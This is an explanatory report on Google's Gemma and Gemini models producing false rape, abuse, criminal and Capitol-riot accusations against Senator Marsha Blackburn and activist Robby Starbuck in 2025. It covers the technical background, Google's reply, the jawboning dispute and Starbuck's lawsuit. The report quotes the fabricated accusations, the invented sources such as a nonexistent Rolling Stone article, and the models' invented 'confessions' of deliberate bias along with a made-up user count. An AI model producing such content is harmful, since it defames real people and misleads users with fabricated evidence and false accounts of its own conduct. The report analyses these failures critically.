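# False sexual-misconduct claims by Google's Gemma and Gemini about US conservatives in 2025

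## What are Gemma, Gemini and Google AI Studio?

On 30 October 2025 Senator Marsha Blackburn (2025) wrote to Google that Gemma, one of its language models, had produced a false accusation of sexual misconduct against her, with links to news articles that do not exist. Android Authority's *Google’s AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet* (2025) reports that Google then removed Gemma from Google AI Studio, its browser tool for developers, but left it available to other software. The activist Robby Starbuck had already sued Google in Delaware on 22 October, alleging that Gemma and Google's better-known Gemini had produced similar statements about him. On 24 July 2026 Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss his case, without deciding whether his allegations are true (*Starbuck v. Google LLC*, 2026).

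Blackburn is a Republican who represents Tennessee. At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing the day before she sent the letter, she questioned Markham Erickson, a Google vice president, about a story Gemma had generated about Starbuck.

Starbuck (2025), in *Complaint*, describes himself as a filmmaker, journalist and activist, and he also lives in Tennessee. According to The Star's *Conservative activist sues Google over AI-generated statements* (2025), he had brought a similar suit against Meta in April 2025. They settled that August, and he advised Meta on AI under the settlement.

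### Answering from memory and answering from search

A language model continues text. It splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, also called weights: billions of numbers that training has adjusted until the model predicts its training text well. For a prompt *x* and an answer made up of the tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, the probability of the whole answer is

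$$P(y_1,\dots,y_n \mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{n} p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

where θ stands for the parameters. Each factor on the right is the probability of one token, given the prompt and everything the model has written so far. No factor tests whether the resulting sentence is true.

The largest version of Gemma 3, which Google released in March 2025, has 27 billion parameters and was trained on 14 trillion tokens, according to *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (Gemma Team, 2025). That is roughly 500 tokens of training material for each parameter, far too much to store word for word. The parameters mostly hold patterns, plus the facts that affected them strongly enough during training, and usually no record of which article a fact came from.

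A model that answers from its parameters alone therefore cannot look anything up. When asked about a person, it writes text that resembles a typical answer to such a question. It writes web addresses the same way, token by token, without visiting the pages. In its model card for Gemma 3, *gemma-3-270m*, Google warns that its models "are not knowledge bases" and may generate incorrect or outdated statements. The card also gives August 2024 as the cutoff date for the training data. A false statement that a model presents as fact is a fabrication, which the companies usually call a "hallucination".

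Search changes the model's input, *x*, but not its parameters, θ. Software around the model sends a query to a search engine and pastes the results into the prompt beside the user's question. The model then continues a text that contains the relevant articles or shows that the search found nothing. Engineers call this grounding. It can make a large difference for a small model. The largest Gemma 3 scores 10.0 on a test of short factual questions answered from memory and 74.9 on a test that supplies the document, though the two tests measure different things. A grounded answer can still be false, because the search may return a bad page or the model may garble a good one, but the model at least has real pages to take its links from.

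### Two families of models

Gemini is Google's main family of models. It is proprietary (Fortune, 2024), meaning that Google does not release the parameters and others use the models by sending prompts to Google's servers. Google's first public chatbot was Bard, which it announced on 6 February 2023 and opened to early users on 21 March. It announced the Gemini models that December and combined Bard and Gemini under the Gemini name on 8 February 2024. Since then, "Gemini" has meant both the models and the consumer assistant that runs on them. The Gemini app had more than 400 million monthly users by May 2025, according to a statement by Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that Starbuck cites.

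Gemma is a separate family of open-weight models, which means that anyone who accepts Google's licence can download the trained parameters and run the model on their own machine. Google released the first two in February 2024, with 2 and 7 billion parameters, and said in its launch post, *Gemma*, that they would run on a laptop. In March 2025 Farabet and Warkentin announced versions with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters in *Introducing Gemma 3*, and by October Google had added one with 270 million. Google estimates that the smallest needs about 240 megabytes of memory in its most compressed form and the largest about 46 gigabytes at the standard 16-bit precision. The smallest fits on a phone, while the largest needs powerful hardware, though a compressed version uses less than half as much memory.

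Anyone who has downloaded a copy of Gemma can retrain it, build it into an app or run it offline, and Google cannot turn that copy off.

At the hearing, Erickson called Gemma "our open-source AI model", according to the exchange that Senator Marsha Blackburn's office published. "Open-weight" is the safer term because Google publishes the model's parameters, but its model card describes the training data only by broad category and its terms forbid some uses.

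Gemma also comes in pre-trained and instruction-tuned versions. A pre-trained version only continues the text it receives. An instruction-tuned version is trained further to respond to requests, and can hold a conversation much as a commercial assistant does. In a sample exchange the Gemma Team published, the model's reply gives its name as Gemma.

Neither Blackburn's letter nor Starbuck's complaint identifies the version or size of Gemma that produced the text, or the page or program used to prompt it. It was probably Gemma 3, the current generation at the time, but earlier generations were still available for download. Not knowing the version also limits what anyone can learn by repeating the prompts now. Google has since released Gemma 4, and Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) describes this family as "not a modification or a fine-tune of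 a prior model". A good answer from Gemma 4 would therefore be weak evidence about what an unidentified Gemma did in 2025.

### A model is not yet a product

When people say "Gemini" or "ChatGPT", they mean the product on the screen, which consists of a model and a good deal of other software. That software can put hidden instructions ahead of the user's question, run searches, and print a warning under the text box. It can also block certain questions before they reach the model and certain answers before they reach the user. None of this changes the model's parameters, but the user may get a very different answer.

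Many such products can use the same model. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists the Gemini app, AI Studio, the Gemini API, the cloud service Vertex AI and AI Mode among the places where the company offers that model. An API (application programming interface) lets a program send prompts to a model and receive its output without a chat page. A shop that wants an assistant on its website would normally use an API and write its own instructions and filters.

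Google AI Studio is a web page where developers can get an API key and type prompts to see how a model behaves before they write any code. Its prompt box is fairly bare, which is reasonable because developers want to see the model's own behaviour. The page is a poor place to ask whether a real person has committed a crime, but this is easy to overlook because it looks a lot like a consumer chatbot.

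Google's safety testing of Gemma 3 followed the same division of labour. According to the Google model card, the company ran its tests without safety filters, so the results describe the model without added safeguards. The card encourages developers to add safeguards suited to their own products. This is sensible as long as a developer stands between the model and the reader, but those safeguards may be missing when somebody types a question straight into a prompt box.

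In a second letter, dated 19 November, Blackburn (2025) attacked the distinction between "consumer products" and "developer models" that Google had drawn in its reply to her. She reported that Gemini did not invent an accusation when given the same question about her, and she took this as proof that Gemma's fabrication came from Google's design and deployment choices. If her result holds up, it shows that Google had a system that handled this question better. But Gemini and Gemma are different models, and Gemini is almost certainly larger. Blackburn does not say how she or her staff accessed Gemini. If they used the Gemini app, it may also have searched the web, so her test does not show whether the difference came from the model or the software around it.

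### "Powered by Gemini"

The court record in Starbuck's case does not clearly separate Gemma from Gemini. Starbuck alleges that Google hosts various tools "powered by Gemini", names Gemma as one of them, and later calls Gemma a chatbot. Adams repeats both points in her account of the facts, citing his complaint, and then uses "Google AI" to mean any or all of the products. Her account is not a finding, because a judge deciding a motion to dismiss assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. Adams writes that she does not intend to express agreement with them.

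Google's documentation describes Gemma as a family of open models "built from the same research and technology used to create the Gemini models". Gemma is therefore closely related to Gemini, but calling it "powered by Gemini" is wrong. The Gemma Team write that they designed Gemma 3 together with Gemini and gave it the tokenizer of Gemini 2.0, which splits text into tokens. They also trained it by distillation, in which a small "student" model adjusts its parameters until its probabilities for the next token come close to those of a large "teacher" model. They do not name the teacher, but it may well have been a Gemini model, in which case Gemma learned partly from Gemini.

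However, all of that happens before anyone types a prompt. Gemma answers using its own parameters, and no Gemini model takes part. Users can check this by running Gemma on a laptop with no internet connection, where it still answers questions even though it can't reach Google's servers.

Describing Gemma as "powered by" Gemini is an easy mistake to make, because Ollama, which distributes models for people to run on their own computers, uses the similar phrase "built on Gemini technology". Calling Gemma a "chatbot" is a smaller mistake, since an instruction-tuned Gemma does chat and Google lists chatbots among the things developers might build with it.

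Others have confused the names further. In the press release *Podcaster and Filmmaker Robby Starbuck Sues Google* (2025), Starbuck's lawyers at Dhillon Law Group attribute the statements to "Google's AI platform, Gemini" and leave Gemma out of that description. Google's spokesman José Castañeda, quoted by PPC Land, replied that the claims mostly concerned hallucinations in Bard that the company had addressed in 2023. After the ruling, Claims Journal (2026) still described the suit as one about Bard. But Starbuck dates all 22 outputs he lists as defamatory between 14 August and 17 October 2025, about eighteen months after Google retired the Bard name. In the body of his complaint, he attributes those up to 21 August to Gemma, those from 26 August to 9 October to Gemini, and the last one only to "Google AI". His account of Bard in 2023 is background, offered as evidence that Google knew of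 the problem.

Evidence about one of these systems may not apply to another. Pichai's figure of 400 million people is for users of the Gemini app, so it doesn't show how many people saw text from Gemma. Similarly, a warning on the Gemini app's page would not establish what AI Studio users saw. Adams reasons that Bard and Gemini "may share a defamatory design" because Google combined the two in February 2024. Gemma was not part of that merger. Google released the first Gemma models about two weeks later as a separate family, so any argument that Gemma inherited a fault from Bard would need a different basis.

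## What did Gemma say about Senator Blackburn, and how did Google respond?

Blackburn brought up Gemma at a hearing about government pressure on technology companies. Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, wanted to examine how the Biden administration had pressed the companies to remove posts about COVID-19 and elections, according to the committee's *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on October 29th* (2025). People in Washington use the term "jawboning" when officials pressure a company informally instead of using a law or a formal order. Erickson's *Written Testimony* (2025) describes how Google handles government requests and lists its AI work on cancer, floods and protein structure, but does not mention Gemma.

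Blackburn spent the first part of her time on Meta and children's safety, then turned to Erickson with a poster of prompts and outputs. In *Transcript*, Lima-Strong (2025) published a lightly edited record of their exchange. Blackburn told Erickson that Gemma had made up a story that someone had accused Starbuck of child rape. She said "then we asked Gemma" whether she had publicly defended Starbuck, and it produced an answer that she had, with made-up articles. She called this a "two degree" falsehood, presumably because the story about her rested on the story about him.

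Blackburn asked what Google was feeding the model, and Erickson answered that Google trains its models on publicly available information. She objected that the story could not have been publicly available, because Gemma had made it up. Both could be right, since he meant the training data and she meant the model's output. When Erickson said it was well known that large language models hallucinate, Blackburn replied, "Well, then you need to shut it down." He said that Google works hard to reduce such errors, and that he was not familiar with her examples but would take her word for them, and she promised to deliver them.

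He therefore confirmed nothing about the outputs on the poster. In her letter the next day, Blackburn wrote that he had characterised such failures as "unfortunate but expected". This was her summary, as he had used neither adjective and had called hallucination "a known issue".

### The story about the state trooper

The letter concerns a different output, which Blackburn told Google's chief executive she had "since learned of". According to the letter, Gemma responded to the prompt "Has Marsha Blackburn been accused of rape?" with a claim that a state trooper had accused her of having a sexual relationship with him that involved "non-consensual acts" and of pressuring him to get prescription drugs for her. The response placed the events in 1987, when Blackburn was supposedly running for the Tennessee State Senate, and included links to news articles in support.

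Blackburn ran for the State Senate in 1998, so the story's date is off by eleven years. A stranger could refute the date more easily than any other detail, since election records are public. She also wrote that nobody had ever made such an accusation and that the trooper does not exist. The passage she quotes does not name him, so nobody can look him up.

Blackburn reported that the links led to error pages and unrelated news articles. A reader who did not click them would have seen what looked like a list of sources. She did not include the addresses in her letter, so it is unclear which news organisations, if any, Gemma cited as having run the story.

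The story is also an odd answer to the question, because most of it is about an affair and prescription drugs. Only the last few words describe anything like rape, and they leave unclear who did what. Most readers would still assume Blackburn was the offender, because the trooper is the one making the allegation.

Nobody seems to dispute that these claims are false. After Blackburn published an opinion piece in the New York Post, Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank, defended Google in *What Senator Blackburn Gets Wrong About Google's AI* (2025). Even he agreed that no such accusation exists and that a Google model had answered "yes" to the question.

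### Google's post on X

Blackburn dated her letter Thursday 30 October and published it the next day. Whitwam (2025) reported in *Google removes Gemma models from AI Studio after GOP senator's complaint* that Google announced the removal hours later.

In a post on X that night, Google said it was removing Gemma from AI Studio but keeping it available through the API. It said it was doing so because people who were not developers had reportedly been asking Gemma factual questions in AI Studio, and it had "never intended this to be a consumer tool or model". The Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *ICYMI in TechCrunch* (2025) reprints a TechCrunch report by Anthony Ha that quotes the post. Whitwam noted that developers could also still download the models.

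The post did not mention the details of Blackburn's letter, but she took credit for the removal. On the Sunday she wrote on X, in a post quoted by the radio station WTMA, that Google had removed Gemma "after I demanded the company take it down". The timing makes it likely that her letter played a part, but Google had other reasons to act, since Starbuck had sued nine days before the removal and the hearing had taken place two days before it. Blackburn had asked Google to shut Gemma down, but it closed only one of the places where people could use it.

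### Four demands and one letter in reply

Blackburn asked for a written response by 5 p.m. on 6 November. Karan Bhatia, Google's vice president of government affairs, wrote to her that day, according to Axios' *Google responds to Sen. Blackburn in AI "hallucination" clash* (2025). He described the outputs as "technical issues common to large-language models impacting users across the political spectrum", and suggested she could see this by asking the question with a non-partisan name. He wrote that problems arise when consumers use small open models that Google did not design as factual assistants, and when users "enter a misleading premise".

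The remark about a misleading premise fits one of Blackburn's examples better than the other. Asking whether she defended Starbuck against an accusation of child rape presupposes that there was an accusation. "Has Marsha Blackburn been accused of rape?" may be a leading question, as Whitwam calls it, but it doesn't presuppose an accusation and can be answered "no".

Axios quoted parts of Bhatia's letter, and Blackburn later described some of it, but neither she nor Google seems to have published the whole text. This is how her four demands compare with the parts that are public:

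| What Blackburn asked for | What Google is known to have answered |
| --- | --- |
| An explanation of how and why Gemma produced the accusation, and whether the cause lay in its training data, its fine-tuning (later training that adjusts a model's behaviour) or the way it runs when someone uses it | A general answer. Bhatia attributed the outputs to a fault common to all such models, and to consumers using a small model with misleading questions. In the published parts he does not choose between the causes she listed. |
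| The steps Google has taken to find and remove political bias in Gemma's training, evaluation and safety review | A denial that the errors affect only one side. The published parts describe no steps. |
| The internal tests, guardrails and filters meant to prevent libel, and why they failed | Nothing in the published parts. |
| A list of measures to remove the defamatory material and to stop Gemma from producing more | The removal from AI Studio. The published parts mention no change to the model itself. |

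On this evidence, Google took one action and gave one general explanation. Its most serious omission was an answer about tests and filters, because Google knows what it tested before release and outsiders mostly don't. The question about causes was harder to answer. Engineers can explain why models fabricate in general, but they may not be able to trace one invented trooper to particular training documents, and Google would have needed the full prompt and settings even to try.

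Blackburn told Axios that Google's reply was a "word salad of excuses" and "a desperate attempt to dodge accountability". Her second letter, dated 19 November and released by her office on 21 November, repeats much of that statement. In it she also compared Gemma with Gemini and argued that everyone who had already downloaded Gemma still had it after Google removed it from AI Studio.

She set no new deadline and asked no new questions, but she expanded her October demand that Google shut down Gemma, writing, "Shut your AI models down completely until you can control them." Taken literally, that includes Gemini, whose behaviour she had just cited as proof that Google could do better. Castro called the demand "an extreme and unnecessary overreaction".

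### Gaps in the public record

Blackburn quoted one sentence of Gemma's response and summarised the rest. Nobody has published the complete exchange, including anything that came before the question. If the user had asked about sexual-misconduct allegations against politicians earlier in the conversation, those questions and answers would have been part of Gemma's input and would have made another allegation more likely.

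It is also unclear who typed the prompt. Fox News, which obtained the letter first, reported that Starbuck's case had led Blackburn to enter it herself. Blackburn wrote only that she had learned of the example. Whitwam guessed that a member of her staff or a supporter had gone looking for a libellous answer, because someone who sincerely wanted to know would hardly use a developer tool. That is speculation, though Blackburn's "we asked Gemma" at the hearing suggests that her office had been trying out prompts. Deliberate prompting wouldn't make the output less false, but it would affect how likely an ordinary user was to come across it.

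For the same reason it would help to know how many times somebody asked. Language models usually choose their tokens partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a model invents an accusation in 2 per cent of its answers to a question. Someone who asks it 50 times has a good chance of seeing at least one:

$$1-(1-0.02)^{50}\approx 0.64$$

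Blackburn's letter doesn't establish how often Gemma produced false accusations against her. It probably did so fairly often if Blackburn or her staff asked only once and got the trooper story, but the rate could have been very low if they asked 50 times and kept the worst answer.

Whitwam points out that AI Studio has controls that can make a model more likely to produce falsehoods. One common control, the "temperature", determines how often a model picks low-probability tokens. Blackburn did not report any settings or say that the output came from AI Studio.

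Castro's article comes closest to an independent repetition of the test. He wrote that only the one-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 gave the false answer, and that the larger versions and other generations did not. This is plausible, since a model that small can hold few facts about any one senator. But he did not publish transcripts, settings or the number of attempts, or say who ran the test. He called the model the smallest of its generation, but Google had already released a 270-million-parameter version, which he may not have tested. He also did not mention a trooper. His account supports the claim that a small Gemma model would answer "yes", but leaves open whether it would produce the same story again.

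His finding about the larger models needs more evidence than he gives, because a few answers without fabrications can't rule out occasional ones. A model that fabricates 2 per cent of the time would still produce no fabrications in ten attempts about 82 per cent of the time.

Still, there is little reason to doubt that Gemma produced something like what Blackburn quoted. Bhatia wrote of "the hallucinations you have seen in Gemma" and did not suggest that Blackburn had made them up, as he might have if Google's engineers had doubted her. The official hearing record, U.S. Senate's *Shut Your App* (2025), may include the outputs on her poster and any written answers from Erickson.

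### Did Blackburn put government pressure on speech?

At a hearing about officials who pressure companies over speech, Senator Blackburn told Google to shut down Gemma, a program that produces text. Jacob Mchangama, who runs a think tank called The Future of Free Speech, objected in *Don't Jawbone AI Companies*. He quoted her remark to Erickson and warned that it "captures a dangerous moment for AI and free expression". He wrote that Google cut off consumer access to Gemma the next day, but the removal came two days after the hearing.

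Blackburn's remark looks more awkward beside what other senators said at the hearing. Cruz had opened it by arguing that the government should not be "the arbiter of truth". Senator Jacky Rosen, a Nevada Democrat, said that "jawboning is bad in all its instances", according to Broadband Breakfast's *‘Jawboning’ Debate Resumes over Big Tech and Government Power* (2025). Rosen was criticizing the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission for his treatment of broadcasters, but her standard would also apply to Blackburn.

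The law allows officials more room than Rosen does. They may try to persuade a company to change what it publishes, but they may not coerce it. *Jawboning Little Tech*, a post from the venture-capital firm a16z, traces this test to *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), in which the Supreme Court ruled against a Rhode Island commission that had sent notices about objectionable books to booksellers' suppliers. Will Creeley, legal director of the free-speech group FIRE, had cited the case at the hearing shortly before Blackburn's turn. He told the senators that the answer in *Bantam Books* was to tell the government that it had crossed a line by "bullying a private entity".

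The Court returned to the test in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). The National Rifle Association alleged that Maria Vullo, who ran the New York department that regulates insurers, had urged insurers to cut ties with it and had privately offered to go easy on one insurer's unrelated violations if it complied. The justices ruled unanimously that these allegations, if true, would amount to unconstitutional coercion, and let the case continue. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* slightly overstates the ruling by reporting that the Court found New York had improperly tried to punish the group's speech.

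To separate persuasion from coercion, courts ask whether someone in the company's position could reasonably take the official's words as a threat of government action. They consider the official's tone, her power over the company, how the company took the message and whether she mentioned consequences. Blackburn's tone was certainly commanding. But unlike Vullo, who could punish the insurers she was talking to, one senator cannot fine Google or take away a licence, and neither of Blackburn's letters contains a threat.

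*Kennedy v. Warren* (2023) is a close precedent. Senator Elizabeth Warren had written to Amazon to complain that its algorithms were promoting a book with false claims about COVID-19. The people behind the book sued her, and a federal appeals court decided that they were unlikely to prove coercion, partly because a lone senator has no power to penalise Amazon. Blackburn's letters are harsher than Warren's, but she also has no power to penalise a company on her own. The Constitution also protects members of Congress from lawsuits over what they say in a hearing, though this protection does not generally cover press releases.

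The same demand is more worrying when it comes from an official with the power to investigate. FIRE criticised Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, for writing to AI companies about their chatbots' answers. FIRE argued that developers would learn that one politically sensitive answer could bring a government investigation.

It is harder to judge whether Google felt threatened. Erickson had just testified that the company makes its own decisions and sometimes refuses government requests, and Google's post gave its own reason for the removal. Whitwam doubts that Google had that much freedom. He points to the antitrust cases against it and the settlement it paid President Trump over his YouTube ban, and concludes that the company "can't afford to give lawmakers more ammunition". If he is right, a senator with no formal power over Google might still get her way because Google would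 be worried about other parts of the government. Courts would find it hard to treat that as coercion by Blackburn, but it is still a good reason for senators to be careful about what they ask for.

Blackburn's letters offer the start of a defence, although she did not write them to answer Mchangama. She called the output "an act of defamation", and she was its target as well as an official. People falsely accused of a crime in print routinely demand that the publisher withdraw the claim, and elected officials should have the same right. Her request was also public, whereas Cruz had complained of officials who "censored in secret". According to testimony on the Senate Commerce Committee's website, government coercion is generally unconstitutional when the speech is protected against direct punishment. Defamation is one of the traditional exceptions to that protection.

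This defence works for the trooper story, but Blackburn asked for much more than its removal. Shutting Gemma down would also have stopped people from using it to translate a letter or summarise a report. She also demanded that Google explain how it removes "political or ideological bias". Any senator may ask for an explanation, and she asked for nothing more on this point, but the demand is even more delicate. Unlike the falsity of an accusation, a model's political slant is a matter of opinion, and a company might feel pressed to produce answers that please the senator.

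All this assumes that the First Amendment protects a model's output. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) argues that it does, but acknowledges a ruling that suggests otherwise. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued a chatbot company after her son's suicide, and the district court refused to dismiss her case on First Amendment grounds. The parties later settled, so no higher court reviewed the ruling.

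Mchangama's objection is therefore stronger in principle than in law. Blackburn probably stayed within the law, but she asked a company to withdraw a whole model because of what it had written about her and an ally. It is hard to see how anyone who objects to jawboning in general could approve of that.

Two bills that came up at the hearing are relevant to the dispute, but neither would settle it. Cruz promised a JAWBONE Act that would let Americans sue the government for coercive censorship, so it would help only where there was coercion. Blackburn was already sponsoring the NO FAKES Act with Senators Amy Klobuchar, Chris Coons and Thom Tillis, and Klobuchar thanked Google for supporting it. That bill deals with digital copies of a person's voice and likeness, so it would not cover a false story that a model writes about someone in text.

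## What does Robby Starbuck say Google's models said about him?

Blackburn's poster at the hearing included a story in which Gemma generated a claim that someone had accused Starbuck of child rape. Starbuck had sued Google a week earlier over a very similar statement and 21 others. In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Starbuck (2025) alleges that Google's models had produced false statements about him for nearly two years. He asks for more than $15 million in compensation, plus punitive damages.

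Nearly everything known about these outputs comes from Starbuck and his lawyers, and no court has tested their account. But Google does not contend that any of the 22 outputs is true (Adams, 2026, *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*).

### Bard and Richard Spencer

Starbuck writes that he first learned of the problem on 13 December 2023. Bard, then Google's public chatbot, had described him as an admirer of the white supremacist Richard Spencer who had called Spencer a "brilliant intellectual" and gone to his events. Starbuck says he has never made a public statement about Spencer. When he asked for sources, Bard listed articles from the Daily Beast, the New York Times and the Southern Poverty Law Center, along with videos, social-media posts and two books. Starbuck says they were all invented, and that the links were dead or led to pages that did not mention what Bard claimed.

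Starbuck says Bard also wrote arguments for putting him to death. He does not quote the prompt, but somebody probably asked for the arguments, since he compares them with Bard's refusal of a similar request about a Democratic congresswoman.

Starbuck then asked Bard whether it had ever lied about him. Bard answered that it had been doing so since October 2023, and that Google had acknowledged the error and apologised to him. Starbuck presents the first part of this answer as confirmation and the second as false, because Google never apologised. He gives no independent evidence for the first part.

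He complained on X the same day and tagged Google, Pichai and Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist for AI. A Google employee who had tested Bard early on contacted him, said she knew two engineers working on it, and asked him to email her the details, which he did. On 22 February 2024 he posted on X again, also tagging Jack Krawczyk, a senior director for Bard, who then followed him. Two days later the employee wrote that she had tried to help and had resigned the day before.

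The part of that email Starbuck quotes gives no reason for her resignation, so it doesn't show that she resigned in protest. He also says his efforts included "direct emails with Google engineers", a claim that ABA Journal's *Google's AI platforms spread 'radioactive lies' about conservative activist, suit says* repeats. The only emails he goes on to describe are those with this employee, and he doesn't call her an engineer.

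Starbuck gives no dated output for the almost eighteen months before 31 July 2025, when his lawyers wrote to Google. They wrote again on 12 August. He says they served correspondence on Google's registered agent and that Google's legal support team confirmed receipt. In Fox Business' *Robby Starbuck on why he sued Google*, he describes the correspondence as cease-and-desist letters and says the accusation of child rape was his "breaking point".

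Neither side gave Judge Adams copies of the letters, so the judge did not know which statements the letters covered. This is a serious gap because both letters predate every output Starbuck is suing over. Google may have received a warning about earlier versions of the same stories, or only about Bard and Spencer.

### What the 22 outputs claimed

The earliest of the 22 outputs on Starbuck's list date from 14 August 2025, two days after the second letter. Fifteen are from 14 to 21 August, including five from the first day. The other seven are from 26 August to 17 October, five days before he sued.

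The list itself attributes everything to "Google AI". To find out which model supposedly produced a statement, one has to match it with the narrative earlier in the complaint, which gives this result:

| Kind of claim | Gemma | Gemini | "Google AI" or no model named | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sexual misconduct, including rape and abuse of minors | 5 | 4 | 0 | 9 |
| Abuse at home, or stalking | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
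| A criminal record, a shooting, or danger to children | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Presence at the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| A false claim of military service | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 14 | 6 | 2 | 22 |

Some of these outputs could go in more than one row. For example, one about the adult film industry is counted here as sexual misconduct but also included a claim that Starbuck withheld performers' earnings. One of the two outputs without a named model is a claim about the Capitol riot that he dates to 20 August. The narrative has no output with that date, but it includes a similar one from Gemma on 19 August. If he got the date wrong, Gemma's total is 15.

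In the last item on the list, Starbuck alleges that on 17 October "Google AI" wrote that he had shot a man in the leg in a Nashville car park in February 2002, in a dispute over a parking space. It named a victim, gave the calibre of the handgun and added that Starbuck had pleaded guilty to a lesser charge. He says he has no criminal record.

The Capitol riot came up repeatedly. Starbuck says he was in Tennessee that day, but under the heading "What We Know for Sure", Gemma's answer cited photographs, a viral video and phone tracking data as evidence that he was near the Capitol. According to techyes' *Google robby starbuck defamation lawsuit ai chatbot*, his settled suit against Meta alleged that Meta's AI had also placed him at the riot.

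Gemma's supposed evidence included one real document, the report of the congressional committee that investigated the riot. Starbuck says it does not mention him.

The complaint describes a good deal that Starbuck is not suing over, including everything it attributes to Bard and two statements it attributes to Gemma: that his name was in the flight logs of Jeffrey Epstein's private jet, and that he was a "person of interest" in Georgia's investigation of attempts to overturn the 2020 election. Dhillon Law Group announced the case as one about "fabricated accusations of murder and child rape". The complaint contains a specific allegation about child rape, but it mentions murder only as "possible implication in a murder", in a series of further claims for which it gives no date, quotation or model.

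The list is also less accurate than the narrative. It summarises a Gemini output of 1 October as saying that Starbuck "engaged in" several sexual assaults, but the passages he quotes present these as women's allegations. According to the list, Gemma placed him "inside the Capitol building", but the quoted text describes a photograph that appears to show him in a doorway and adds that he disputes it. Another entry dates his supposed abuse of a woman who was a teenager in the early 2000s to "November 2023", which in the narrative is when she supposedly came forward. Few readers would think well of him after reading either version, but the narrative is the better guide to what the models wrote.

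The stories contradict each other. Starbuck has been married once and still is, but Gemma's answers mentioned an ex-wife called Heather on 15 August and an ex-wife called Amanda on 19 August. An accuser called Jessica appears in answers from five different days, three from Gemma and two from Gemini, with a different story each time. Gemini's answer in September included a claim that a woman called Emily had accused him of unwanted advances during a recording session, while its answer in October included a claim that an Emily had accused him of assaulting her after a political event in 2011. Anyone who saw a single answer would have found a fairly detailed case against him, but a second answer would have given them good reason to doubt both.

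### The Rolling Stone article

Starbuck alleges that the models cited dozens of non-existent sources. He says that on 14 August Gemma first mentioned a Rolling Stone article, along with reports by NBC News and the Tennessee Holler. Gemma allegedly described all three as confirming that he had made unwanted advances and pressured women for sex in exchange for career opportunities. He says the links were dead and none of the articles exists.

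By 15 August, Gemma's account of the Rolling Stone article included an accuser, "Anya Romanovsky", whom Starbuck had supposedly kept pressuring for sex after she said no. When the user asked for more about the article, Gemma also claimed that he had punched her in the face, leaving her with a black eye and a cut lip, and had thrown a lamp that narrowly missed her head.

On 21 August Gemma used Rolling Stone as a source for four more stories:

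- Starbuck had used "black ops" tactics, possibly including illegal campaign finance.
- He had sexually abused a teenager called Brittany McPhail, whom he knew through a youth group.
- He had been at the Capitol riot.
- He had worked in the adult film industry, where he pressured performers into scenes they did not want to do.

Finally, on 1 October, Gemini cited Rolling Stone for Emily's accusation about the political event.

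If the magazine had really published such a damaging profile, it would be odd for nobody to have heard of it. The example is troubling because asking for more information, which is a sensible way to check a claim, produced a more violent version of the story on 15 August. A user who did not click the links could easily have come away more convinced.

Starbuck treats this as one fictitious article that kept returning, but he gives no headline, author or date for it, so the models may have invented a new article each time and attributed it to the same magazine. Rolling Stone is famous and publishes investigations of this kind, so the repetition would not be a great coincidence. Gemini's use of the magazine's name in October is the hardest to interpret, because Gemini is a different model and would not normally have had access to what Gemma wrote in August. Either Gemini named Rolling Stone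 without being given the name, or the user's question mentioned it. Starbuck does not quote the question.

Starbuck alleges that "Google AI" credited a real Wall Street Journal reporter with an invented article dated 29 November 2023, under a headline that misspelled his first name. It also listed broadcasters who had supposedly covered the allegations, including Joe Rogan and the conservative hosts Glenn Beck and Matt Walsh.

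### Retractions and "admissions"

According to Starbuck, Gemma withdrew some of its claims on the first day. When a user pressed it about the sexual abuse accusations, it replied, "I fabricated that information, and that is absolutely unacceptable", and added that there were no credible allegations that he had abused a minor. But the same reply also said that the women had actually accused him of workplace mistreatment and emotional abuse, although Gemma had invented the women too.

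Starbuck says that on the same day Gemma also wrote that "at least 8 women" had publicly accused him, and that some of the accusations concerned the rape of minors, which it had just denied. He presents these outputs as coming after the retraction, but he gives no times and doesn't say whether they came from the same conversation. If the user had started a new conversation, Gemma's input would not have included the retraction.

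Gemini did something similar over a longer period. On 9 September, after listing four women who had supposedly accused Starbuck of misconduct in the music industry, it wrote that it had "a specific and dangerous tendency to fabricate information" about him. It suggested that Google might have to shut it down, temporarily or permanently. Three weeks later, it produced the accusations about Emily and several other women.

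Starbuck puts much more emphasis on a second group of statements, in which the models seem to incriminate Google. On 14 August Gemma wrote that Google was "likely the party that would be legally responsible" and that he could sue for defamation. Gemini later wrote that the problem was "a deliberate, engineered bias", not just a bug, and was meant to damage people Google's executives disagree with politically. It wrote that Google's main motive was to silence a critic of its "censorship policies", and that it was disclosing this in the hope of exposing the company.

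Gemini's output also stated that "approximately 2,843,917 unique users" had received its falsehoods about Starbuck, and that Google had not acted when Gemini tried to raise the alarm. Starbuck repeatedly cites the user figure as evidence that other people saw the statements.

There are good reasons to distrust the figure. An approximate number would not normally be exact to the last user. Starbuck also seems to give two dates for it. His narrative places it directly after Gemini's statements of 9 September, but his introduction gives it as the total on the day he filed the complaint, more than six weeks later. If both are right, the count did not rise at all in that time, although he alleges that the false statements continued. More fundamentally, a language model can invent a confession as easily as an accusation, because it ordinarily has no access to other users' conversations or its maker's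 motives.

Adams reports that Google made a simpler objection in court, arguing that Starbuck asks the court to believe both that Google's AI routinely misrepresents the truth about him and that its confession of bias is true. Google also suggested that manipulative prompts had produced the confession. Adams declined to disregard the statements before the two sides had exchanged evidence, but that procedural ruling does not make them reliable.

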